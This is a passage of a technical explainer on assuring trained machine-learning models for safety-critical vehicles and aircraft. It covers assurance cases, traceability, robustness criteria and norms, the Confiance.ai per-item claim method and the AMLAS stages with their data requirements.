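# Preconditions for implementing a trained model in a safety-critical system: linking engineering items to assurance claims

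## Trained models, engineering items and assurance claims

A machine-learning model is a function with numerical parameters, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Manufacturers would like to use such models in aircraft, cars and trains, for example to read road signs or detect a person on the track. These are safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure can injure or kill people. Before engineers build a model into one of them, someone has to show that the model has the properties its safe use depends on. The usual example is robustness, such as still recognizing a stop sign when the picture is slightly darker.

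For decades, engineers have shown that ordinary software meets its safety requirements by recording links between those requirements and lines of code. This method stops working when the software's behaviour comes from learned weights, and what should replace the links is still disputed.

### From requirements to a running model

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, use the example of a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car. Engineers start with requirements for the whole car, including that it will drive in the UK. From these they derive requirements for the model, which might specify the signs it must tell apart and how often it may be wrong. They also write down the conditions under which the system has to work, such as rain, darkness and speeds up to some limit. Together, these conditions are called the operational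 design domain (ODD). The requirements and the ODD are already engineering items, meaning anything that a development activity consumes or produces.

Data collection uses the requirements to produce two separate items, a training dataset and a verification dataset. The team photographs signs and adds artificial samples for situations that are too rare, costly or dangerous to photograph. It makes the images from different sources consistent, and people label them. The verification dataset may contain images that were chosen to probe a weakness and would be out of place in training.

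Training uses the training dataset and the engineers' choices of model type, loss function (a formula that scores how wrong an output is) and hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm). It produces a model and, if the team is careful, a log of the run. The engineers hold back part of the training data to check the model during training, and they call this "validation". Ashmore and colleagues note that software engineers use the same word for an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. Documents in this area use both meanings, so it is worth checking which one a writer intends.

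Verification takes the model, the verification dataset and the requirements as inputs. The team runs the model on images not used in training and computes its error. It may also try to prove some properties mathematically. The output is a verification result, and if the result is bad, the team collects more data or trains the model again. Each iteration produces new versions of the datasets, the log and the model, so it later matters exactly which version a test report covers. Strictly, "trained model" means the model as it exists in the training framework after training and this design-stage verification are complete.

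Training frameworks run on large machines, but the car has only a small processor. The engineers therefore export the model, either as a file or as a precise specification called a model description. Implementation turns this export into the implemented model, which is the same model as code or hardware on the car's processor. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same step for aircraft and warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies unless someone controls them rigorously. These discrepancies matter because the team ran its design-stage tests on the trained model, while the car will run the implemented one.

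Finally, the team integrates the implemented model with the car's conventional components, monitors the whole system in operation and updates it. Data that the cars gather on the road can go back into the datasets, which changes everything that depends on them.

### Claims, evidence and the assurance case

A claim is a statement about an item or system that can be true or false and that somebody has to support. For example, "The verification dataset shares no image with the training dataset" is a claim. Evidence is a result offered in support of a claim, such as a test report, a proof or a review record. Evidence does not establish a conclusion by itself, so engineers write an assurance case to connect it to the claim. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a group within the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), adopts a definition of an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact"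 that contains claims, the evidence and explicit assumptions behind them, and the arguments that connect them.

A simple example without machine learning is an aircraft with three identical computers that each calculate the same command. A circuit called the voter compares the three results and passes on the value that at least two of them share. The developer claims that no single fault upstream of the voter leads to a wrong command, because the two working computers outvote the faulty one. That reasoning fails if one fault can corrupt two computers together, or if the voter does not pick the majority value. So the developer tests the voter and carries out a common-cause analysis, which is a search for anything the computers share that could corrupt more than one of them.

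The common-cause analysis matters because a shared fault can be much more frequent than coinciding independent faults. Suppose each of the three computers gives a wrong value on one flight in a thousand (p = 0.001), independently of the others. Then at least two are wrong on the same flight with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three flights in a million. If a shared power supply also corrupts all three on one flight in ten thousand, that fault is about thirty times more frequent than independent failures of two or more computers.

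Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose community standard the same SCSC group maintains. For the three computers the diagram would hold these elements:

- Goals, which are the claims. The top goal is that no single upstream fault leads to a wrong command. Below it sit two sub-goals: no single fault corrupts two computers, and the voter outputs the majority value.
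- A strategy, which records how the top goal breaks down into sub-goals. Here it is to argue over the ways in which a fault could get past the vote.
- Solutions, GSN's word for references to evidence: the common-cause analysis and the voter test report.
- A context, such as the aircraft type and the hardware version that the goals refer to.
- An assumption, which the argument takes as true without proof. One might be that crews replace a failed computer before the next flight.
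- A justification, which gives a reason for a choice in the argument. The strategy makes sense because commands can reach the control surfaces only through the voter.

Laying the argument out like this makes it easier to criticize. The voter can fail too, and a test of whether it picks the majority today is poor evidence about whether it will fail later. The top goal covers only faults upstream of the voter, so this omission is not strictly an error, but a reviewer would want another goal covering failure of the voter itself.

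SCSC also sets conditions on the evidence at the bottom of the argument. Evidence should be relevant, and the developer should justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. A report on last year's voter circuit, for example, would need such a justification. Evidence should also be trustworthy, which requires, among other things, that competent people compile or approve it and that the organisation keeps it under configuration control. SCSC accepts that a case under construction will contain claims with no evidence yet. The argument may then be logically valid although the case as a whole is not yet sound. A developer can therefore write the argument early and use it to identify the remaining work. SCSC lists deployment among the decisions the case should inform.

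### How conventional software ties code to requirements

Traceability means recorded links that let a reader go from a claim to the exact items and versions that support it, and back again. In conventional safety-critical software, these links extend down to the code. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to maintain links in both directions between software requirements and design components, and between design components and code. It also requires links between the software requirements and higher-level requirements, system hazards and verification activities. NASA requires the link between design and code only for its more critical classes of software (A to C), but the link between requirements and verification is also required for the lower classes in the rule.

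Suppose a requirement reads: "The system shall warn the crew when cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet." A line of the program compares the cabin altitude with 10,000 and switches on a warning. According to NASA, engineers typically record the link between the two in a comment beside the code or in a traceability matrix, a table that relates requirements to design and code. A reviewer can follow these links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, or up to find code that no requirement calls for, which is itself a concern in an aircraft. If the limit changes to 9,000 feet, the links also show engineers which line to edit and which test to repeat.

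Aviation certification relies on tracing requirements to the code that implements them, which Bezzecchi and colleagues call "requirement to line of code" practice. They observe that the main standards, including DO-178C for airborne software, assume that engineers specify behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests.

### Why the links break at the weights

The program that runs a neural network is short and would pass this kind of review without much trouble. One layer of a simple network computes

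y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of learned numbers, and f is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. A few loops are enough to compute it, and they trace to a requirement that the software shall compute this formula. But the ability to tell a speed limit from a stop sign is in W and b, and the requirement about formulas has nothing to do with that.

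A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights in W. During training each weight w moves in small steps,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a batch of examples and η is the step size. After many thousands of steps, nearly every image in the training dataset has had some influence on nearly every weight. Why does one particular weight equal 0.0137? The only full answer is the entire training run. Which requirement does it serve? All of them, slightly. Conventional software contains tables of numbers as well, such as the fuel settings for an engine, but an engineer can say what each entry is for.

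The aviation industry worked on this problem early. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee called G-34 and WG-114. In a keynote on the committee's work, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, said it had more than 500 engineers and listed the difficulty of relating code to requirements among the challenges of certification. The committee's Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and systems and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), is a gap analysis of how and why regulators and developers cannot rely on those standards for machine learning.

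*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later slide presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, sets out three concerns and the conventional practice that each one disrupts.

A trained model's design comes from data, whereas conventional engineers start from knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data specify what correct functioning is, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. If a dataset contains no photographs of the bilingual signs in Wales, for example, it specifies a model that need not read them, and only a requirement written independently of the dataset can show that the omission is a mistake.

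Humans also cannot directly understand a trained model's design. People write conventional software for others to read and audit, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from a file of weights. Some of the usual substitutes for reading fail as well. For example, testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. High coverage therefore doesn't show that testing was thorough.

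The remaining concern is that a machine developed the low-level design, and that design does not trace directly to functional needs, which breaks traceability in the strict sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee found traditional methods insufficient *on their own*. Those methods still matter because the loops that multiply and add need ordinary traceability, but these loops account for very little of what the software does.

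Some traceability also remains in the learned part, though it is coarser. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed model. This record is useful after an accident or when someone finds a fault in the labels, but it does not show that the training was sound. Even these coarser links are hard to make. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which works within EASA's framework, still considers it a key challenge to define the operational domain, the ODD of the component and then the neural networks, and to keep these traceable to one another.

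### What the developer must show before implementation

Engineers can usefully tie a requirement to a dataset, a training log or the trained model as a whole, but not to a single weight. Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues (2022), in *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases*, start from that level. They first ask which activities make up the engineering process and which items each one consumes and produces, then which properties those items should have and how the activities can fail.

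It makes sense to check before implementation, because any fault in the trained model carries over to the implemented one. A precondition is a property that the developer must show an item to have before the activity that receives the item may start. Candidate preconditions for implementing the road-sign model include that the training images cover the ODD, that the trained model is robust, and that the model description leaves the implementer nothing to guess. Deciding which of these are necessary, and what would count as having shown them, is harder than listing them.

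Capella is a modelling tool in which systems engineers draw activities and the things that pass between them. Its term for an engineering item that passes from one activity to the next is "exchange item". Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* describes an extension that lets users attach properties to exchange items and combine these properties into conditions on an activity, which then act as a form of contract. An exchange item is different from an "exchange format", which is a file format, such as ONNX or NNEF, for moving a model between training and deployment tools. A trained model can be an exchange item in a Capella diagram whatever its file format.

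There are four competing views on how to link engineering items to assurance claims. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more formal link between items, expected properties and evidence, so that each item has claims for which the developer must argue. The AMLAS method, the subject of *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), instead builds one argument that covers data, training and verification. Under a standard such as the aviation committee's ED-324, the developer must meet a list of objectives by producing the evidence each one requires. In the fourth view, engineers first model the data flow and then derive the argument from that model.

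## First view: each item carries a claim that must be argued

The idea of attaching a claim to each engineering item comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme that began in 2021, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. Nearly fifty academic and industrial organisations took part, according to *Trustworthy AI*, a page by IRT SystemX, the institute that led the programme. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), the programme's white paper, describes the programme as part of a state initiative on securing and certifying systems that use AI. Between 2022 and 2024 a group that included Eric Jenn, Vincent Mussot and Florent Chenevier developed a method for arguing about trained models and the items around them.

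In this method an engineer picks one item, such as the trained model, names a property it ought to have, and argues that the item has that property. The argument then determines which tests, proofs and reviews the team must do. Adeljouma and colleagues described this in 2022 as going from the engineering process to the assurance case "and vice-versa". Going from the assurance case back to engineering is less common, since developers often write the case around whatever evidence they already have.

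### Six steps from an item to a plan of work

For the model that reads British road signs, the steps would go like this:

1. The engineer selects an item in the workflow, a diagram of the development activities and what passes between them. Here it is the trained model.
2. The engineer selects a property for the item, in this case robustness. Adeljouma and colleagues wrote such claims with blanks for the system and the property, so that one sentence serves many projects.
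3. The engineer takes the generic argument for that property. This is an argument template, a reusable assurance case with blanks to fill in and choices to make.
4. The engineer adapts the template to the project's context and budget. A proof might be out of reach for a very large network, for example, or a team might have no time to train the model again.
5. The remaining branches of the argument end in evidence that doesn't exist yet. The engineer lists it: a test report, a proof, a record of how training went.
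6. The engineer adds the activities that will produce this evidence to the workflow.

The last step can start the process again, because an added activity may produce a new item that needs properties of its own. For example, if the team darkens test images to see whether the model can still read them, the set of darkened images is a new item. One property it needs is that the images look like real dusk, not just like a photograph with the brightness turned down.

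Obeo, the company that built the tool support, describes engineers refining claims until they are easy to prove or "consensually deemed true". This stopping rule is practical and probably unavoidable, but consensus is weak support if everyone involved has learned the same wrong thing about cameras. A reviewer would do well to start with the claims that rest on consensus.

### How a property becomes a condition for starting implementation

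The method needs a workflow to attach its claims to, and in 2024 no standard described the development of a machine-learning model in enough detail. In *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois explain how the programme drew such a workflow in Capella. The outline came from draft standards, including the aviation committee's, and the details came from the programme's own documents and interviews with its researchers. The diagrams are nested, so an engineer can open the activity of evaluating the trained model, then open the robustness evaluation inside it, and reach steps small enough for a particular software tool.

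Properties belong to the items that pass between these activities, and conditions to the activities that receive them. For the road-sign model, the condition on implementation might be

robust(M) and covers(D, O) and unambiguous(S)

where M is the trained model, D the training dataset, O the operational design domain and S the model description. Each of the three parts needs an argument. If the argument for robust(M) is incomplete, implementation may not start, however good the other two are. This is how "the trained model is robust" stops being a remark in a report and becomes a precondition.

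Keeping the property and the condition separate is useful because several activities can use the same item. For example, a team preparing a closed-track demonstration might use the same trained model but not need it to be robust. The property and its argument stay with the model, and each activity uses the properties it needs.

Obeo calls these conditions a "contract". In programming, a contract states what a piece of code may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if that assumption holds. Read this way, the implementation team may assume that the trained model is robust without investigating it again, but must deliver code that behaves as the trained model did. If the car later misreads a slightly dark stop sign, the contract also helps to show whether the model was never robust or the implementation lost that property.

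In the Capella extension, users can refer from one property to another, draw the arguments in GSN, and generate a document that lists the items, their properties and the arguments for them. They can also keep glossaries for the terms in their claims. Glossaries matter because a word like "robust" has many meanings, and a contract fails if the training team argues for one of them while the implementation team relies on another.

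Obeo describes the conditions as text, so a person has to judge whether an argument is good enough to satisfy one. The extension shows the condition and links it to its argument, but doesn't check whether the condition is met.

A strict condition can also delay useful tests. Engineers often want to put an unfinished model on the target processor early to see whether it fits in memory. If the contract forbids any implementation before the robustness argument is complete, they may discover very late that the model is too big. A sensible team would presumably apply the condition only to the version it intends to release.

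### What "robust" means, and three ways to require it

The programme's robustness template is about local robustness. A model f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the class that the model chooses, such as "stop sign", and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The model is robust at x if no change of size ε or less alters its answer. A robust model can still be wrong. For example, a model that classifies a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every input within ε of that picture, is robust at that picture.

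For each x, r(x) is the largest radius at which this holds. It may be large for a photograph of a clean sign in good light and tiny for one of a half-hidden sign. The precondition concerns the model as a whole, so the engineer needs a rule for combining many radii into one verdict. The template contains three such rules, called criteria.

Take five test images whose largest robust radii are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6.

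- Share of robust samples. The engineer fixes a radius and counts the images that reach it. At radius 0.2, four of the five do, so the model is 80% robust.
- Robustness of all samples. The engineer looks for the radius that every image reaches, which is the smallest of the five: 0.1.
- Mean radius. (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.3.

Whether this model is "robust" depends on which of these numbers the requirement specifies. In the table, this is model A. Model B has a radius of 0.18 at every image. Model C has a radius of 0.01 at four images and 1.46 at the fifth.

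| Requirement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of samples robust at radius 0.2 | 80%, pass | 0%, fail | 20%, fail |
| All samples robust up to radius 0.15 | 0.1, fail | 0.18, pass | 0.01, fail |
| Mean radius at least 0.3 | 0.3, pass | 0.18, fail | 0.3, pass |

Model C is the worrying one because it passes on the mean even though almost any disturbance could change its answer on four images out of five. Its robustness on the remaining image is high enough to raise the mean above the threshold. It's hard to think of a safety argument in which that would be acceptable. The mean may be useful for comparing two versions of a model during development, but it is a poor precondition without a second criterion.

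A requirement that all samples be robust is harder to meet with fifty thousand test images than with fifty, even for an identical model. Adding images can never raise the minimum robustness and will often lower it, since eventually one will lie close to the boundary between two classes. The share of robust samples doesn't have this problem, because it settles towards a stable value as images are added. However, a share of 80% leaves one image in five unprotected without showing which ones, so the unprotected images could all be stop signs.

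The template also doesn't supply the numbers. Someone has to set the radius at 0.2 and the share at 80%, and a good reason for those values can only come from the system, from how much the camera's picture varies and what happens when the car misreads a sign.

### Choosing how to measure distance

The engineer also has to choose a norm, the formula for the distance between two inputs. The template allows two. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the changes to the n numbers that make up an image, then

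L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

L-infinity = the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

The L2 norm adds up change over the whole picture, while L-infinity depends only on the number that changes most. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If dusk lowers every number by 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If instead one white pixel fails and turns black, three numbers change by 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is √3, or about 1.7.

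So dusk is a bigger disturbance than the dead pixel in L2 but a smaller one in L-infinity. A person would hardly notice either. The appropriate norm depends on what the engineers expect to go wrong with the picture, and neither norm is a good measure of some disturbances, such as rain on the lens.

A robustness result in one norm often implies only a weak result in the other. If an image with 150,528 values is robust up to an L2 radius of 0.2, it is guaranteed to be robust up to an L-infinity radius of 0.2/√150,528, or about 0.0005. Cameras commonly record brightness in 256 steps, each about 0.004 wide on this scale, so the guarantee covers a uniform darkening of roughly an eighth of one step. If the glossary doesn't specify the norm, two teams can agree on "robust up to 0.2" and mean guarantees that differ by a factor of several hundred.

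### Robust by design or by verification

The remaining major choice in the template is the strategy. The team can build robustness into the model (by design) or check whether a finished model is robust (by verification). Three criteria, two norms and two strategies give twelve combinations, not counting the choice of a family of methods.

The best-known example of robustness by design is Lipschitz design, in which the engineer limits how fast the network's output scores can change as the input changes. This limit gives each image a minimum robust radius. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data, also loosely fits this category, though it provides no such bound. A team that uses it still has to examine the result, so design and verification are less clearly separated than a tree diagram suggests.

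*On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) separates formal verification methods from statistical ones. A formal method tries to prove mathematically, from the network's weights, that no input within the radius changes the answer. A statistical method estimates the probability that an input within the radius changes the answer. If a tool draws 1,000 random disturbances within the radius and none changes the answer, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the disturbances in that region do. This result is useful, but it doesn't establish local robustness as defined above, which allows no exceptions.

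The remaining option is to test the model with known attacks, which one of the programme's tools does. One such attack is projected gradient descent, which alters an image in small steps in the direction that increases the model's error. If an attack succeeds, the radius must be smaller than the distance the image was moved, but a failed attack doesn't establish a minimum radius, because a better attack might have succeeded.

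This difference affects the verdict on a precondition. Model A has true radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, though in practice nobody knows them exactly. Suppose a formal tool proves radii of 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, while the closest successful attacks are at 0.12, 0.25, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9. If the requirement is a mean radius of at least 0.3, the model fails on the proofs, which give a mean of 0.21, and passes on the attacks, which give about 0.4. Attacks can refute the claim that the model meets the requirement, but only proofs can support it. A report that treats attack distances as robust radii makes models look more robust than they are.

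Formal proof isn't always possible. Awadid and Robert note that some models are too complex or have no formal specification, and that the choice to use formal proof also depends on whether the tools accept the type of model, how many dimensions the data has, and whether anyone will accept the proof. Awadid and colleagues report that the programme recommends testing first and attempting formal verification only if the tests go well. A team might therefore follow two branches of the template in sequence instead of choosing between them. This order seems right because testing takes less effort, and a failed test saves the team the work of attempting a proof.

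### From a chosen branch to a task sheet

Suppose the team settles on the share of robust samples, the L2 norm and Lipschitz design. The goals that belong to formal verification of an unconstrained network now have no role, and the engineer removes them from the argument together with the evidence they would have needed. What remains is short enough to turn into a task sheet. For the road-sign model it might contain:

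- before training, build the network from layers that respect the Lipschitz limit, and have someone review the mathematics;
- after training, check that the final weights still respect the limit, and file the result with the training log;
- compute the guaranteed radius for each image in the verification dataset, and report the share that reaches 0.2;
- compare that share with the required 80%.

The engineer began with a property of the trained model, but the first task changes an activity that comes before training. A team that chooses Lipschitz design after its model is finished has to train a new one. The constraint can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images, so satisfying the robustness condition may make a separate performance condition harder to meet. Someone has to consider the two arguments together, even though each has its own template.

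Mussot and colleagues have tools that automatically produce verification and validation plans from such arguments, for specific properties. This plausibly saves work, because the list of tasks follows from the argument tree once the engineer has made the choices.

### What the testing branch looks like in practice

Awadid and Robert describe the programme's procedure for testing robustness in more detail. It starts from a requirement that sets the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of disturbance. For road signs, this could be a loss of at most 3 percentage points of accuracy when the picture gets 30% darker. The engineer picks a tool, darkens the test images, runs the model on them and compares its accuracy with that on the original images.

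The tools cover more than small changes measured in a norm. AIMOS, for example, simulates camera faults: noise from the electronics, blur from vibration or poor focus, and pixels, lines or columns lost when the sensor fails. These faults resemble what a car will meet more closely than an abstract radius does. But the result holds only for the disturbances the team tried, and an average over a dataset can hide how many predictions changed. If accuracy drops from 96% to 94%, the model may have got 2% of the images newly wrong, or 5% newly wrong and 3% newly right.

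If the loss stays within the limit, the model satisfies the requirement. If the loss is far above the limit, the engineer stops and reports the failure. If it is only slightly above, the procedure allows the engineer to reduce the disturbance until the model passes. Suppose the model loses 3.5 points at 30% disturbance and 2.8 points at 25%. The engineer has learned something useful about the model's range, but the original requirement is still unmet, and a precondition that mentions 30% should still block implementation. The team can retrain the model or ask the system engineers whether the car could manage without the sign reader in deeper dusk, but it should not quietly write 25% into the claim.

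Awadid and Robert say that the programme evaluated this procedure on industrial cases, including weld inspection and demand forecasting, but that confidentiality prevents them from publishing the detailed results, so outsiders must judge the procedure mostly on its logic.

### The case for the method, and where it falls short

The strongest point in favour of this view is that a team that chooses the argument early knows what it has to build and measure while that is still easy to do. The Lipschitz example shows how much work a late choice can add. Adeljouma and colleagues also wanted to help engineers choose among unfamiliar techniques according to the actual risk. They planned a workbench that would show several strategies for the same property, with the applicability and limitations of each, and let users move from an item to its properties and arguments.

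That makes the choices visible, at least while the team is making them. A reviewer can ask why the team tested a model it could have verified formally. But if the unused branches disappear from the finished argument, the reason for the choice may be lost too. A simple remedy is to keep the template with the finished case and record the reason for each choice as a GSN justification. Jenn, quoted by Obeo, mentions capturing the alternatives as one of the extension's benefits.

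Choosing early is also hard because the team knows least at the start. In *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) make this point about robustness, for which there are many approaches at different levels of maturity. They propose scores for how far to trust each branch.

A more basic limit in 2024 was that the programme had written only a few templates. For a property without one, the engineer has to construct the argument from scratch, and the method provides a good place to record it but little help in making it. Experts have to write the templates and update them as techniques change. Awadid and colleagues also wrote that the workflow did not yet cover every engineering step, and that the programme had tried individual methods on use cases but still had to try sequences of them on a single use case. Impact analysis, which would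 identify the arguments that a change to an item affects, remained future work.

The method gives each property an argument, but it also needs an argument that the properties together are sufficient, which more templates would not provide. A team could show that a road-sign reader has a robust model, a representative dataset and an unambiguous description, yet have left out a property that its safety depends on. AMLAS instead starts with the safety requirements on the system.

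### After the programme

In March 2024 the programme opened its methods and tools to researchers and companies, as IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) announced. These then passed to the European Trustworthy AI Association, a new non-profit in Brussels. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) dates its creation to September 2025 and lists more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools that it inherited. The association had made about 30 open-source product releases during a trial year before its founding, and it planned to add members and new tools in 2026. Its summary does not mention assurance cases. Because the document is only a few pages long, the omission is weak evidence that anyone has abandoned them, but the association evidently does not emphasize them.

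Thales, one of the companies behind Confiance.ai, has kept the programme's W-shaped life cycle in its *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*. The first V covers the model's development, and the second covers its implementation on the target hardware. Engineers turn properties such as robustness and stability into requirements with metrics and satisfaction criteria. The selected model is ready for implementation only once it meets all its requirements in the development environment, which completes the first V.

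Thales keeps the precondition but describes no GSN argument or assurance case to go with it. Its engineers use review, analysis and traceability to check that the requirements are correct and complete. This takes less work than arguing for every property separately, and it will be more familiar to people who certify aircraft software. However, it relies heavily on those reviews. If the satisfaction criterion for robustness is a mean radius of 0.3, model C passes. A reviewer then has to notice the problem without an argument that explains why a mean should count as robustness.

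Capella is still under active development. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Capella* lists release 7.1.0 on 10 July 2026, but that doesn't show whether anyone maintains the assurance-case extension. Obeo built the extension at IRT SystemX's request, and the institute deployed it to its own users.

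## Second view: one argument covers data, training and verification

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, comes from a group at the University of York. It derives claims about the model, its data and its training from the safety requirements on the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages, each of which adds a part to a single GSN argument. The guidance covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples before the system goes into service.

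People who hold this view think the safety argument has to cover how the team collected the data and trained the model, as well as how the model scored in verification. Suppose the road-sign model reads 99% of its verification images correctly. That figure would mean little if the developers had trained on the same images, if many of the labels were wrong, or if the photographers had worked only in June, yet the test report could look the same in all of these cases.

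### Six stages and 34 lettered items

Hawkins and colleagues give each engineering item a letter, A to Z and then AA to HH. Of the 34 items, six are argument templates and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 are descriptions, requirements, datasets, logs, test results and the model. The table leaves out the templates. "ML" stands for machine learning.

| Stage | Starts from | Produces | Claim |
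|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A system safety requirements, B operating environment, C system description, D component description | E safety requirements allocated to the component, G argument | The component satisfies E in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | E | H ML safety requirements, J validation results, K argument | The model satisfies E, because H is a valid translation of E and the model satisfies H |
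| 3. Data management | H | L data requirements, M justification of L, N development data, O internal test data, P verification data, Q data generation log, S data validation results, T argument | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | H, N, O | U model development log, V model, X internal test results, Y argument | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | H, P, V | Z verification results, AA verification log, CC argument | The model satisfies each requirement in H |
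| 6. Deployment | A, B, C, V, EE operational scenarios | DD erroneous behaviour log, FF integration test results, HH argument | The component still satisfies E inside the system |

The hazard analysis behind A happens before AMLAS begins. The argument includes the explicit assumption that engineers allocated the right safety requirements to the component, and the safety case for the whole car has to support that assumption. AMLAS therefore links the model's properties to the safety of the system, but it can't compensate for a hazard that nobody identified.

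The requirements in E don't mention neural networks or metrics, and they account for the rest of the system. For example, if a radar can detect what the camera misses, the component may be required to do less. In stage 2, engineers translate E into quantities they can measure on a model, always including performance and robustness. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough, because some errors are worse than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

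Developers usually train many candidate models in stage 4 and choose one using the internal test data. If none is good enough, they go back to the data or the requirements. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers then verify the chosen model. They must check each ML safety requirement by testing, formal proof (where the first view's robustness template would fit) or both. In stage 6, engineers connect the model to the sensors and the rest of the car, test the complete system, and plan for the errors they expect. For example, the car might count a pedestrian as present only if the model finds one in most of the last few frames.

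Two points in this sequence work like preconditions. The model is tested on the verification data only after its developers consider it fit for release. The deployment claim also presupposes stage 5, because the claim is that the component *still* satisfies requirements the model has already satisfied. However, the verification results are not listed as inputs to stage 6, so a team that wants an explicit condition on implementation, like the ones in Capella, has to write one.

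### Assurance claim points

The argument's central claim is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements, and the evidence for it comes from stage 5. The claim's context consists of the model V and the three datasets N, O and P. A context element in GSN only names something, so it gives the reader no reason to think that the labels in P are right or that the developers never saw P.

An assurance claim point is a small black square on the diagram. It marks an item that the reader needs a reason to trust, and refers to a separate argument that gives that reason. In AMLAS, the data argument T supports the claim points on the datasets, and the learning argument Y supports the one on the model. Keeping these arguments separate makes the main argument short enough to follow, and a reviewer who doubts the data labels can go straight to argument T.

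The York group had developed the idea in a forerunner of AMLAS, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues. They put six claim points on their main argument, one each for the safety requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. They also wrote a general template for the separate arguments, in which the team fills in which activities ensure which qualities of which item. For the model, the team might claim that adding synthetic pictures to the training data made the model more robust.

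If one of these separate arguments fails, the main argument still has the same structure, but the reader has less reason to believe it. There is a separate dispute about how much less, and whether that can be quantified.

### From a safety requirement to data requirements

In stage 3, engineers turn each ML safety requirement into requirements on the data. These cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, four qualities that Ashmore and colleagues proposed for datasets in 2019.

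Data are relevant if they match the setting where the system will operate. For a car, a typical requirement is that every image comes from a camera mounted roughly where the car's own camera will be, which rules out aerial views. The evidence for relevance is an analysis of the remaining differences between the data and that setting. If a team uses scans from American hospitals for a British diagnostic system, it should explain how patients, equipment and policies differ and why those differences don't matter. Simulated images need the same analysis, since every simulator leaves something out.

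Completeness is about whether the data cover everything that can vary. Hawkins and colleagues take a model that tells 43 road signs apart, in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, early in the morning. With a hundred images of each combination the team would need almost 1.7 million, and the list still leaves out dirt on the lens. So the evidence is usually a record of which combinations are missing, with a reason why each gap is tolerable.

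Data accuracy is mostly about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the same images both by majority vote and by discussing their disagreements. The measured errors of an unchanged model were 30% lower with the labels reached by discussion. Evidence of accuracy can include a rule that three people agree on each label, an expert's check of a random sample, or data from several independent sensors.

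Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind. A dataset with equal numbers of every class can still be unbalanced in another way. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure using records that were 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it for women too. Picardi and colleagues give a case in which pedestrians pushing bicycles had caused earlier failures. The data requirement in that case is that the training set contains enough examples of such pedestrians, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented.

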